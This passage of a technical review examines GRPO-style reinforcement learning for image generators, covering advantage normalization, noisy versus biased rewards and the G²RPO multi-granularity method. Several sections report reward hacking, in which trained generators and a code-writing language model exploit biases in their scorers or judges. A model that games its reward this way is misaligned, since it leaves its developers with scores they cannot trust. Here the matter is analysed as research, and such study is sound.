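Whether near-tied groups get too much weight depends on which standard deviation the training code divides by, and accounts of Flow-GRPO disagree about this. Liu and colleagues' formula in the Flow-GRPO paper uses each group's standard deviation, and the ExploreNet paper describes the method the same way. According to Lee and colleagues, however, Flow-GRPO's implementation subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of all scores in the batch. These descriptions could both be accurate if the code differs from the published formula, so we can't tell from the formula alone which rule produced Flow-GRPO's published results.

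The difference is large for the two groups of CLIP scores from Sun and colleagues. If they make up a whole batch, the advantages are:

| Group | Divided by group spread | Divided by batch spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.360, 0.370, 0.380, 0.390 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.71, −0.57, +0.57, +1.71 |
| 0.366, 0.367, 0.368, 0.369 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.17, −0.06, +0.06, +0.17 |

Batch scaling keeps the tenfold difference between the groups, so a near-tied group has little influence. It doesn't correct reversals within a group, because both rules divide all the group's scores by the same number.

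Batch scaling also changes the balance between the reward and the KL term. The batch's standard deviation includes differences between prompts, some of which score higher than others regardless of the generator. If scores vary by 0.005 within groups and the groups' averages vary by 0.030, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.030, and a typical advantage is 0.16 instead of 1. The same KL weight then constrains the model about six times as strongly relative to the reward. Models from two papers that report the same KL weight may therefore have been trained under quite different constraints.

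The recommender study compared group scaling with batch scaling, leaving the rest of the standard method unchanged. After 2,000 steps, group scaling gave higher recall in six of ten settings and batch scaling in four. Most differences were around half a percentage point or less, and the largest was 1.2 points in favor of group scaling. But the rewards were pass-or-fail, which limits how much group scaling can change the weights, so the difference could be larger with image scores.

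The disagreement also affects the evidence for the illusory advantage. Wang and colleagues saw oversaturated and dark pictures from models they trained with Flow-GRPO, and they explain these defects with the group-spread formula. If their code used batch scaling, as Lee and colleagues say Flow-GRPO's does, the pictures became oversaturated and dark even though near-tied groups had little weight.

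## What random error and consistent bias each do over a training run

One reversed advantage does little harm, because a training run contains thousands of groups and later updates can undo the mistake. But errors that always favor the same kind of picture add up over the run instead of cancelling out.

### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

In an invented example, each group moves the model 1 unit toward better pictures, 0.2 units toward more saturated ones, and 10 units in a random direction. After 100 groups, the model has made 100 units of real progress and moved 20 units toward saturation. The random moves typically add up to 100 units, because the sum of independent errors grows only with the square root of their number. After 10,000 groups, the model has made 10,000 units of progress, and the bias has moved it 2,000 units toward saturation, twice the total of about 1,000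 from random error.

Real training is less favorable than this because progress slows as the pictures approach the best the model can do. The bias keeps increasing saturation for as long as that raises the score.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews faulty verifiers (programs that mark a language model's answers right or wrong). It classifies an error as random if, among equally correct answers, the error is unrelated to anything about the question or the answer. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

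The same distinction applies to images. A generator can learn to make darker pictures, so it can exploit a reward model that overrates dark pictures. This requires the images in a group to differ in darkness, but small differences are enough. Each update makes the pictures slightly darker, and the next group varies around the new average.

### Flipping the rewards of whole groups

Random error is easiest to analyze when it reverses all the rewards in a group at once. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained language models to write short Python programs. The reward $r_i$ was the share of a problem's three tests that program $i$ passed. With probability $p$, they inverted every test result in a group, so $r_i$ became $1-r_i$.

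Inverting the rewards changes the group's mean from $\bar r$ to $1-\bar r$. Each difference from the mean then becomes $(1-r_i)-(1-\bar r) = -(r_i-\bar r)$, while the spread stays the same. The group's advantages $A$ therefore turn into $-A$, and on average the model trains on

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At a flip rate of 30%, the expected advantages are 0.4 times as large as they would be without noise, but they point in the same direction. If 100 groups all push the model the same way with equal strength, together they have the effect of about 40 clean groups, give or take 9.

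This calculation leaves out some practical effects. Plesner and colleagues show that once the model has moved far enough for clipping to take effect, an advantage and its reversal no longer cancel exactly. The remainder pulls the probabilities back toward their old values. The optimizer also rescales each update using the sizes of recent ones, so a signal 0.4 times as strong doesn't make learning exactly 0.4 times as fast.

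They trained Qwen3 8B, an open language model, on 374 problems and tested it with accurate rewards on 90 others. These are average scores from two late checkpoints, over three to six runs per flip rate:

| Flip rate | Expected advantage | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

The untrained model scored 0.487. Flip rates up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, although the uncertainty at 20% allows for a drop of nearly three points. The fall at 40% is consistent with random error mainly slowing learning, since the signal was only a fifth as strong and the runs were no longer than the others. At 50%, the test results carry no information on average, and the scores varied widely between runs.

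A smaller experiment used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after training with accurate rewards, 0.604 with 5% of rewards flipped and 0.603 with 30% flipped. Each trained score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, and the differences between the trained models are less than one question. The training method was a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of individual tokens. The result shows that a model can still learn when many rewards are flipped, but not that flipping them improves learning.

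### Why preference scores may be less forgiving

Errors in image scores usually affect individual images and change the order within a group, and they rarely reverse the whole group. Plesner and colleagues found individual errors more harmful than whole-group reversals. When they flipped 10% of answers individually, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group flips and 0.900 without flips. GLM4 9B showed a similar difference. Most of these comparisons rest on only one or two runs.

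Tied groups are a likely reason. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, flipping the whole group leaves them tied, so the group produces no update. If each answer instead has a 10% chance of being flipped, at least one flips in about 81% of such groups, and the error then produces full-sized advantages, as it does in near-tied groups of images.

The flips in these experiments were also independent of what the model wrote, and Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up. An image reward model, by contrast, gives the same picture the same score every time, and its error may depend on color, texture or composition, all of which the generator can learn to change.

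The same paper gives an example of errors that depend on the answer. The reward came from another language model's judgment of whether each program would pass, instead of from running the tests. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model reached a test score of 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the experiment doesn't show which errors the model exploited.

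*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests consistent bias using verifiers that always give the wrong reward to answers with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training slowed, stopped improving or collapsed. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how training will turn out.

There is some evidence that random error is tolerable when training image generators too. In the Pref-GRPO study, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on the results of pairwise comparisons between images, and in one run they flipped the result of each comparison with a probability of 10%. On UniGenBench, their benchmark of 600 prompts, the model scored 61.30 before training, 69.46 after training without flips and 67.92 after training with them. The model trained with flips thus kept about four fifths of the improvement on UniGenBench, and about 95% on GenEval.

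They chose a 10% flip rate to match typical disagreement among people, but this may be too low. ImageReward's annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs. If each annotator departs from a shared judgment independently, this implies an error rate of about 22%. The flips were also random, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a shared bias, such as a preference for bright colors.

### Pictures that drift toward the scorer's taste

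Wang and colleagues attribute both the collapse into oversaturated pictures under HPSv2 and the drift toward dark pictures under UnifiedReward to the illusory advantage. Both effects seem to come from consistent bias, because each reward gave the pictures a recognizable look, while random error should pull different runs and prompts in different directions.

All these runs used FLUX.1-dev, 5,000 prompts, 25 denoising steps and groups of eight images that shared their starting noise. Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on content benchmarks and with scorers that took no part in training:

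| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |

Training on HPSv2 made the model worse at following prompts. Its largest drop on UniGenBench was in style, from 83.90 to 75.20. Yet its PickScore and ImageReward scores both rose. The reward models were trained on similar kinds of human choices and may all score vivid pictures higher, so agreement among them is weak evidence that quality has improved. The content benchmarks, in contrast, can miss flaws in appearance. Scores on them rose after training on UnifiedReward even though the pictures became unnaturally dark, because a dark picture can still contain the right objects.

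Wang and Yu describe the excess detail in their trained models' images as a way to "hack" the reward model. In their examples, training on PickScore tends to add texture, while training on HPSv2 brings out fine detail and changes the light and shadow. They did not measure how common these effects are. The added detail also appeared with their cleaner sampler, so leftover grain can't be the only cause.

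Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied such failures more systematically in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of by denoising. Its images therefore have no error from coarse denoising steps or leftover sampler noise, so any drift must come from something else, such as the rewards.

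Training ran for about 3,000 steps with one of four rewards: an HPS model, an object detector, a vision-language model that judges whether the image fits the prompt, or the HPS model and the detector together. HPS training produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colors, and its metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training with the detector or the vision-language model led to simpler scenes centered on the requested objects. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable, but the pictures still looked saturated.

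Structural faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head appeared under every reward. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which both images had the same prompt but only one had such a fault. The HPS model gave the image without the fault a higher score in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing. ImageReward reached 68% and UnifiedReward 65%, counting ties as half correct. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs.

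A scorer that fails to penalize faults such as distorted shapes doesn't push the generator toward them. But it overrates every faulty picture, so if brighter colors or easily detected objects happen to come with distortion, nothing in the reward prevents it.

How much harm HPS training did depended on the model. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, rated the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that need world knowledge:

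| Model | Training reward | Fit to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Janus-Pro 1B | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |

The smaller model improved on all three measures, while the larger one improved only in aesthetics. A weak generator probably has many faults that the scorer can detect, so a higher score usually means a better picture. As the generator improves, more of the remaining differences in score come from the scorer's biases. This shift could also happen within a single run, which would explain why training often helps at first and does damage later.

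Hong and colleagues then added a reward that penalizes visible faults. The larger model's realism rose from 0.475 to 0.661, well above its level before training, while aesthetics fell from 0.653 to 0.582. This suggests that the missing penalty was a major cause of the unrealistic pictures.

### Whether error from coarse steps averages out

The shift in score from coarse denoising steps can act as random error or as bias, depending on why it differs between images. Let $\tau_i$ be the amount of fine texture in image $i$ and $\bar\tau$ the group's average. The image-specific shift at $n$ steps can then be split into

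$$d_i(n) = \beta(n)\,(\tau_i-\bar\tau) + e_i(n).$$

The last part, $e_i(n)$, covers accidents such as a long step that happens to blur one face more than another. If these accidents are unrelated to anything the generator can control, they average out over many groups.

The first part doesn't. In the earlier fox example, using five steps lowered the score of the furry close-up more than the score of the fox against a plain sky. If this happens for most prompts, $\beta(5)$ is negative, and a run that always uses five steps will keep favoring plain pictures. The model would learn this preference even if users later generated pictures with 50 steps, which would have rendered the texture well.

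The bias could also have the opposite effect. When every training image is somewhat blurred, one with exaggerated texture may look the sharpest and score highest. The generator would then learn to add too much texture, and the excess would become visible when it takes more steps. This might contribute to the crowded pictures that Wang and Yu saw, since they trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with 6 steps and tested it with 28. But PickScore may favor texture at any step count.

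The effect of leftover grain on reward scores can also be split into random error and consistent bias. Grain shows most in smooth areas, so a reward model that penalizes it would consistently give higher scores to busy pictures.

The size of $\beta(n)$ is unknown, because no study of GRPO on flow models appears to have separated the two parts. The MixGRPO run that did well with only 8 steps is mildly reassuring, but the learned scores used to judge it might not reflect a gradual change in style.

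### Skewed clipping as a rival explanation

Reward hacking may also come from the way GRPO limits its updates. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, trace it to the probability ratio $r_t$ that clipping is meant to limit. For a Gaussian step of length $h$, with $\Delta\mu$ for the old center minus the new one, its logarithm is

$$\log r_t = -\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2h} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{h}}.$$

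The second term is positive as often as it is negative, but the first is never positive, so the ratio tends to fall below 1. The ratio for high-scoring images then rarely reaches the upper limit of $1+\delta$, so clipping does little to restrain their reinforcement, and the model can move too far toward whatever earns a high reward.

The reported mean ratio was below 1. With exact probabilities, the ratio would average 1 over the old model's samples, even though its logarithm averages below 0. The shift therefore suggests a cause in the implementation, such as averaging the log-probabilities of the numbers in the latent instead of adding them.

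Measurements from Flow-GRPO partly support the explanation. No ratios exceeded the upper limit at any denoising step, while many fell below the lower limit, but only at the last step. At the other steps, clipping had almost no effect in either direction, so weak clipping may be as much a cause as one-sided clipping.

GRPO-Guard adds the first term back to center the ratios and rescales them so that all steps have a similar range. It also evens out the gradients, which differed about twentyfold between steps in Flow-GRPO. Wang, Liang and colleagues trained models without a KL term and judged picture quality by the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, set to 1 for the untrained model:

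| Generator and reward | Standard method: reward | Standard method: quality | GRPO-Guard: reward | GRPO-Guard: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 1.16 | 23.3 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
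| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.02 |

The standard method was Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion and DanceGRPO for FLUX.1-dev. At nearly the same training reward, GRPO-Guard always preserved more image quality than the standard method. People also clearly preferred its results when they compared 100 pairs of images for each of two tasks, GenEval and text rendering. Since both methods trained on the same rewards, the way the model is updated must account for part of the damage.

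GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate and a much narrower clipping range, which may explain some of its advantage. But in a separate comparison on text rendering, centering the ratios alone considerably reduced the loss of quality, so at least part of the benefit seems to come from that correction.

This explanation is compatible with reward bias, since the reward determines which way the model drifts and clipping affects how far. Even with GRPO-Guard, training on GenEval reduced Stable Diffusion's quality to 0.89, and Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the reward model can still cause reward hacking.

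The PickScore run also shows that learned scores can misrepresent image quality. The model trained with ordinary Flow-GRPO reached a quality score of 1.16, well above the untrained model's, but its pictures showed distorted bodies and almost the same face for every random seed.

### What Flow-GRPO gained and lost

A model can still learn a great deal from an imperfect reward. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained using Flow-GRPO, with the GenEval reward and a KL term. They generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts not in the training data. The share of correct images rose from 51% to 91% under a strict rule that requires exactly the right number of each object.

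For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colors, the untrained model could already solve almost every prompt given enough attempts. Training made it more reliable, so that one image from the trained model was as likely to be correct as the best of 4 to 10 from the untrained one. For spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, training raised accuracy from 16% to 94%. The untrained model had failed in all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 spatial prompts, but the trained model got 93% of images right on those 31. Zhang and Liu suggest that successes on some prompts corrected a weakness that affected many.

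The main drawback was reduced variety. The average difference between images for the same prompt, measured with an image-recognition network, fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. Some of this decline was harmless, since wrong images differ from one another in many ways and having fewer of them reduces variety. But for spatial relations, where variety fell the most, the model tended to repeat a single layout.

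A version trained without the KL term scored about the same overall, but its pictures had pale, uniform backgrounds and almost identical compositions, which the reward allowed. Its success rate fell by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the version with the KL term. For "a white sandwich", the success rate was 28% before training, 84% after training with the KL term and 3% after training without it.

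The prompt "a purple bear" shows how a consistent error can change what a model draws. The untrained model drew a purple toy, which the object detector classified as a teddy bear and marked wrong every time. The model trained with the KL term kept drawing the toy and failing, while the one trained without it learned to draw the animal and succeeded every time. Because the same detector supplied the training reward and judged the results, this change counts as an improvement, even though a purple toy bear is a reasonable answer to the prompt.

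## Combining advantages from several denoising step counts

Averaging repeated measurements is the usual way to reduce random error. Repeating an ODE finish exactly would give the same score, but changing the number of steps gives a new image to score. Granular-GRPO (G²RPO) uses this to evaluate each denoising direction several times. *G²RPO* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. The earlier comparison of coarse and fine finishes comes from the same paper.

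### Randomness at a single step

Scores must be matched to a denoising step before they are averaged, and G²RPO does this with a procedure called Singular Stochastic Sampling. The sampler draws one starting noise for the whole group and follows the ODE to a chosen step $k$, so all the images share the state $x_k$. From there it takes 12 separate SDE steps, each with its own random noise $\epsilon_i$, to reach 12 different next states. All later steps follow the ODE. The 12 finished images differ only because of the noise added at step $k$, and training applies their advantages to that step alone.

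The shared state also simplifies the update. The network sees the same input for all 12 images, so it gives them the same velocity, and the 12 random steps have the same center. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the random step and clipping has not yet taken effect, the objective's gradient with respect to that center is

$$\frac{1}{G\,s}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Training therefore moves the center toward the kicks that led to high scores and away from those that led to low ones. This takes one pass through the network for the whole group, while other methods need one for each image. The latent contains more than 100,000 numbers, so random kicks are almost at right angles to one another. As a result, when an advantage has the wrong sign, the other images' advantages do little to correct the error it causes in the center.

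Zhou and colleagues use 16 denoising steps and train only the first eight, with a new group for each. According to their supplement, the scheduler has a shift of 3. In its usual form, this setting replaces each evenly spaced time $t$ with $3t/(1+2t)$, which puts more of the steps at high noise levels. The eight trained steps would then cover only the range from $t=1$ to $t=0.75$, where the layout takes shape. The later steps are not trained directly, but they still change because the same network computes the velocity at every step.

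### Three finishes for each direction

The second component, Multi-Granularity Advantage Integration, changes how the method scores each direction. For one prompt and one trained step $k$, the full procedure is:

1. Draw a starting noise and follow the ODE to $x_k$.
2. Take $G$ random steps from $x_k$, giving $G$ next states.
3. Finish each next state three times with the ODE sampler, taking every remaining step, every second step and every third step.
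4. Score all $3G$ images.
5. Within each granularity, subtract the mean of the $G$ scores and divide by their spread.
6. Add the three advantages of each direction.

The training code does this for all eight steps and then updates the network with the usual clipped objective, without a KL term. With groups of 12, one prompt requires 288 scored images, compared with 96 for a single granularity.

It is unclear exactly which steps the coarse finishes keep. The printed formula lists them as 1, 1 + λ, 1 + 2λ and so on, where λ is 1, 2 or 3, but its last term doesn't always belong to that sequence. Step 1 is the last one before the finished image. If the coarse finishes keep it, they end with the same short step as the fine finish and lose less texture than they would with evenly spaced steps.

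Here are the four images from the earlier example, with one fine and one coarse finish:

| Image | Fine advantage | Coarse advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.39 | +0.82 | +2.20 |
| B | +0.28 | −0.54 | −0.27 |
| C | −0.28 | +1.09 | +0.81 |
| D | −1.39 | −1.36 | −2.75 |

(The sums use unrounded advantages.) Image A is back in first place, but training still reinforces C and discourages B, whereas with the fine scores alone it would do the opposite. If the fine scores were exact, adding the coarse ones would only turn the update about 25 degrees away from the right direction. Combining the two is useful only if the fine scores also contain errors, which they probably do, since even the finest finish in training has far fewer steps than the 50 used in evaluation.

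Image C is also a counterexample to Zhou and colleagues' claim that the method gives a sample more weight only when it beats its peers at both coarse and fine scales. C is below average on the fine finish, but the method sums the advantages, and C's coarse advantage is large enough to make the total positive.

### Why the order of operations matters

Normalizing within each granularity removes the shift that coarse steps cause in the whole group's scores. In the example, normalizing all eight scores together would give every coarse image a negative advantage, including the coarse versions of A and C.

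Normalizing before adding also preserves some information about how far the finishes agree. If $J$ sets of advantages each have a spread of 1 and their average correlation is $\bar r$, their sum has a spread of

$$\sqrt{J+J(J-1)\,\bar r}.$$

When the normalized advantages from three step counts are added, their sum has a spread of 3 if they agree completely, 2.6 if their correlation is 0.64 (as in the four-image example), and 1.7 if they are uncorrelated. A group whose ranking depends on the number of steps therefore influences the update less than one whose ranking is stable. This partly corrects the excessive weight of near-tied groups, since their order is the most likely to change between step counts. Averaging the raw scores first and normalizing once would remove this effect, because every group would have a spread of 1.

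But separate normalization can also give error too much weight, as it does in near-tied groups. If finishing the denoising in fewer, coarser steps removes the texture that distinguished the images, their scores move closer together, and normalization scales up the remaining differences. That granularity then counts as much as the finest one, even if most of the spread in its scores is error.

### When three scores are better than one

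Suppose that quality and score error have equal variance in each finish, and that some share of the error is the same in all three. Averaging reduces the remaining, independent part of the error variance to a third and leaves the shared part as it is. With normally distributed scores and large groups, the result is:

| Evaluation | Correlation with quality | Advantages with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
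| One finish | 0.71 | 25% |
| Three finishes, no shared error | 0.87 | 17% |
| Three finishes, half the error shared | 0.77 | 22% |
| Three finishes, 90% of the error shared | 0.72 | 24% |

Much of the error is probably shared, because the same reward model scores all three images and the two made with fewer denoising steps are likely to lose the same kinds of texture. Combining the advantages can cancel only errors that are specific to one image.

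Adding finishes that are much less accurate than the finest one can make the signal worse. If the errors are independent, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the quality spread, the finest finish alone gives the wrong sign for 15% of images. Summing all three raises this to 17%, because the method weights them equally.

Zhou and colleagues could measure how much the errors overlap by correlating the three sets of scores within each group. They do not report these correlations, although their training runs already produce the scores.

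They do suggest another mechanism, based on bias rather than random error. In their view, scoring only one granularity gives too much weight to fine detail and too little to the structure of the picture. Coarse finishes contain less detail, so structure should have more influence on their scores. If the coarse and fine scores have different biases, adding them could partly offset both. The evidence is eight pairs of images, in which the model trained on a single granularity tends to produce too much texture and fragile structure. The explanation may well be right, unless the scores of coarse finishes favor exaggerated texture, in which case adding them would make the problem worse.

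### What the extra finishes added

Zhou and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 300 iterations on 103,700 prompts from the HPSv2 dataset, and tested it on 400 others with 50 steps per image. In the main experiment the reward combined HPS-v2.1 and CLIP Score, whose advantages they added together. The last column below gives the share of the total improvement over the untrained model that came from going from one granularity to three:

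| Metric | Untrained | One granularity | Three granularities | Share from extra finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (training reward) | 0.305 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 6% |
| CLIP Score (training reward) | 0.388 | 0.395 | 0.406 | 61% |
| PickScore | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.235 | 11% |
| ImageReward | 1.040 | 1.421 | 1.483 | 14% |
| UnifiedReward | 3.621 | 3.688 | 3.783 | 59% |
| UniGenBench++ | 61.59 | 66.32 | 69.21 | 38% |

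UniGenBench++ extends UniGenBench and uses a large vision-language model as the judge. All six metrics improved, including the four not used in training, so the extra finishes improved more than the fit to the training reward.

Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that singular sampling alone can already overfit HPS-v2.1, CLIP Score and PickScore, so these metrics can't capture the full benefit of multiple granularities. That fits HPS-v2.1 and PickScore, but CLIP Score gained more from the extra finishes than from everything else. CLIP Score mostly measures content, as UniGenBench++ does, so perhaps coarse finishes help the model learn content in particular. UnifiedReward and the UniGenBench++ judge are both vision-language models and may share some preferences, so they aren't fully independent confirmation.

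Each result comes from one training run with one random seed, so the smallest differences could be chance. Intermediate versions of the method give some reassurance:

| Finishes | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP Score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.372 | 0.395 | 1.421 | 3.688 |
| Every step and every second | 0.375 | 0.404 | 1.468 | 3.759 |
| Every step and every third | 0.378 | 0.404 | 1.465 | 3.760 |
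| All three | 0.376 | 0.406 | 1.483 | 3.783 |

The two versions with one additional finish scored almost the same, and both were clearly ahead of the single granularity on three of the metrics. About three quarters of the gain in ImageReward and UnifiedReward came with the first additional finish. Averaging independent errors would give the same proportion, since the error variance falls to a half with two scores and to a third with three, but other explanations could also produce diminishing returns. HPS-v2.1 was highest with two finishes, though the margin may not be meaningful.

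### How much comes from single-step randomness

With a single granularity, G²RPO already had most of its lead over DanceGRPO on HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward. In the same experiment, DanceGRPO scored 0.331 on HPS-v2.1 and 1.128 on ImageReward, and MixGRPO scored 0.363 and 1.436. Single-granularity G²RPO beat MixGRPO on HPS-v2.1 but was slightly behind on ImageReward, CLIP Score and the UniGenBench++ average. It beat MixGRPO on those three metrics only with additional granularities.

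The DanceGRPO baseline seems weak. For training on HPS-v2.1 alone, Zhou and colleagues measured an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.353, while Xue and colleagues report 0.372 for their own run. Xue and colleagues' run with both rewards scored 0.343. The two groups' untrained models scored almost the same, so different versions of the scorer probably don't explain the gap. Against the 0.372 result, singular sampling's lead shrinks from 0.023 to 0.004.

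The methods also differ in how much they explore. Zhou and colleagues chose a noise setting of 0.7, arguing that their more precise reward can tolerate it. With Flow-GRPO's noise formula, which they use, this gives $\sigma_t = 1.21$ at $t=0.75$, compared with DanceGRPO's constant 0.3. Trying more varied directions early in denoising could help regardless of how the method assigns credit.

### Losses that averaging did not repair

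Training on HPS-v2.1 alone is a better test of what the method does about consistent bias:

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP Score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.305 | 0.388 | 1.040 | 3.621 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 0.375 | 1.233 | 3.548 |
| MixGRPO | 0.378 | 0.358 | 1.266 | 3.421 |
| G²RPO, one granularity | 0.376 | 0.351 | 1.286 | 3.469 |
| G²RPO, three granularities | 0.385 | 0.355 | 1.313 | 3.487 |

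G²RPO had the highest HPS-v2.1 score, but its CLIP Score and UnifiedReward ended well below the untrained model's. The extra finishes recovered only about a tenth of what the single-granularity version had lost on each metric. One would expect this if HPS-v2.1 has the same bias at every granularity. Adding CLIP Score to the reward recovered far more, raising UnifiedReward from 3.487 to 3.783 and CLIP Score from 0.355 to 0.406.

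Some bias remained even with both rewards, as the categories of UniGenBench++ reveal:

| Category | Untrained | DanceGRPO | MixGRPO | G²RPO, one granularity | G²RPO, three granularities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 84.60 | 76.00 | 80.80 | 73.70 | 76.20 |
| Layout | 71.08 | 80.78 | 81.34 | 76.68 | 79.29 |
| Grammar | 60.83 | 59.63 | 59.49 | 60.70 | 58.82 |
| Attribute | 66.77 | 73.72 | 74.04 | 75.53 | 79.91 |
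| Compound | 47.04 | 64.95 | 64.82 | 65.21 | 70.36 |
| Text | 39.48 | 34.77 | 34.77 | 41.09 | 46.55 |

Style fell by 10.9 points with one granularity, and adding more granularities restored 2.5 of them. All the trained models lost points on style, and MixGRPO lost the fewest. Style also fell more than any other category when Wang and colleagues trained on HPSv2 in the Pref-GRPO study, so the reward model probably favors a particular look. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak results for style and layout to overfitting, which narrows the range of outputs. They say that multiple granularities effectively reduce that risk, but the style results support only a slight reduction.

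The extra finishes improved every category except grammar, where G²RPO scored below all the other models. The largest gains were in rendered text and compound prompts. The size of the text gain is a little surprising, since thin strokes are easy to lose in a coarse finish. Perhaps lettering that stays readable after a few long steps is bolder and better formed.

### Trained models at 10 and 20 steps

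Zhou and colleagues also tested the models trained on both rewards with fewer denoising steps. Each cell gives the scores at 10, 20 and 50 steps:

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.289 / 0.300 / 0.305 | 0.939 / 1.034 / 1.040 | 3.504 / 3.575 / 3.621 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.325 / 0.329 / 0.331 | 1.129 / 1.136 / 1.128 | 3.576 / 3.586 / 3.569 |
| MixGRPO | 0.358 / 0.363 / 0.363 | 1.431 / 1.430 / 1.436 | 3.641 / 3.651 / 3.661 |
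| G²RPO | 0.378 / 0.376 / 0.376 | 1.519 / 1.511 / 1.483 | 3.805 / 3.806 / 3.783 |

On these metrics, G²RPO's model scored slightly higher at 10 steps than at 50. Its CLIP Score also fell a little, from 0.408 to 0.406, and its PickScore was 0.235 at every step count. Zhou and colleagues say that using multiple granularities made the model more robust to the number of steps.

The table doesn't isolate that effect, because it has no row for G²RPO with a single granularity. DanceGRPO and MixGRPO, which use one granularity, also remove most of the dependence on step count. Between 10 and 50 steps, their HPS-v2.1 scores rise by 0.006 and 0.005, while the untrained model's rises by 0.016. Training on images made with few steps may be enough to teach a model to make good-looking images with few steps.

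G²RPO takes this further than the other methods do. Its training images take between 6 and 16 steps in total, counting those before and after the random one. That range includes 10 steps but stops far short of 50, so the slight decline at 50 could mean that the model has adapted to coarse sampling. Such adaptation would help someone who wants fast pictures, but it isn't evidence that the advantages were more accurate. Training on coarse images can still bring gains at higher step counts. Tong and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on six-step images and tested it with 28 steps, and TurningPoint-GRPO beat Flow-GRPO.

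### The cost of the extra finishes

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the extra sampling time as a limitation and put the overhead at about 45.7%. Over the eight trained steps, they count a total of 100 denoising steps with a single granularity and 184 with all three. The 84 extra steps are 45.7% of the new total, but an 84% increase over the original 100.

The total doesn't match the printed formula either, which adds half and a third of each step count, both rounded down, to give 48 + 31 = 79 extra steps. Rounding the thirds up would give 84, so the code may do that. Counting only the steps after the random one, which needs just one pass for the whole group, gives 72 extra steps on top of 92, or 78%. By any of these counts, the extra finishes increase the sampling work by roughly four fifths. They also triple the number of images to decode and score, but the finished model generates images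 as fast as before.

The difference in computation is larger with DanceGRPO, which takes 192 passes through the network to generate a group of 12 images with 16 steps each. G²RPO generates eight groups per prompt, which takes about 1,100 passes with one granularity and almost 2,000 with three. It saves some computation during the update because each group shares a velocity. Zhou and colleagues plot their learning curves against training steps, so the curves show that G²RPO learns more per step, but not that it learns more per GPU hour.

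Savani and colleagues raise a similar objection to all methods that branch from one random step. Every trained step needs its own set of finished images, so the number of passes grows with the square of the number of denoising steps. Their method ran about 1.5 times faster per epoch than the released code of *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025), which also branches at a single step but scores each branch only once. They did not time G²RPO.

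### Other explanations for the gain

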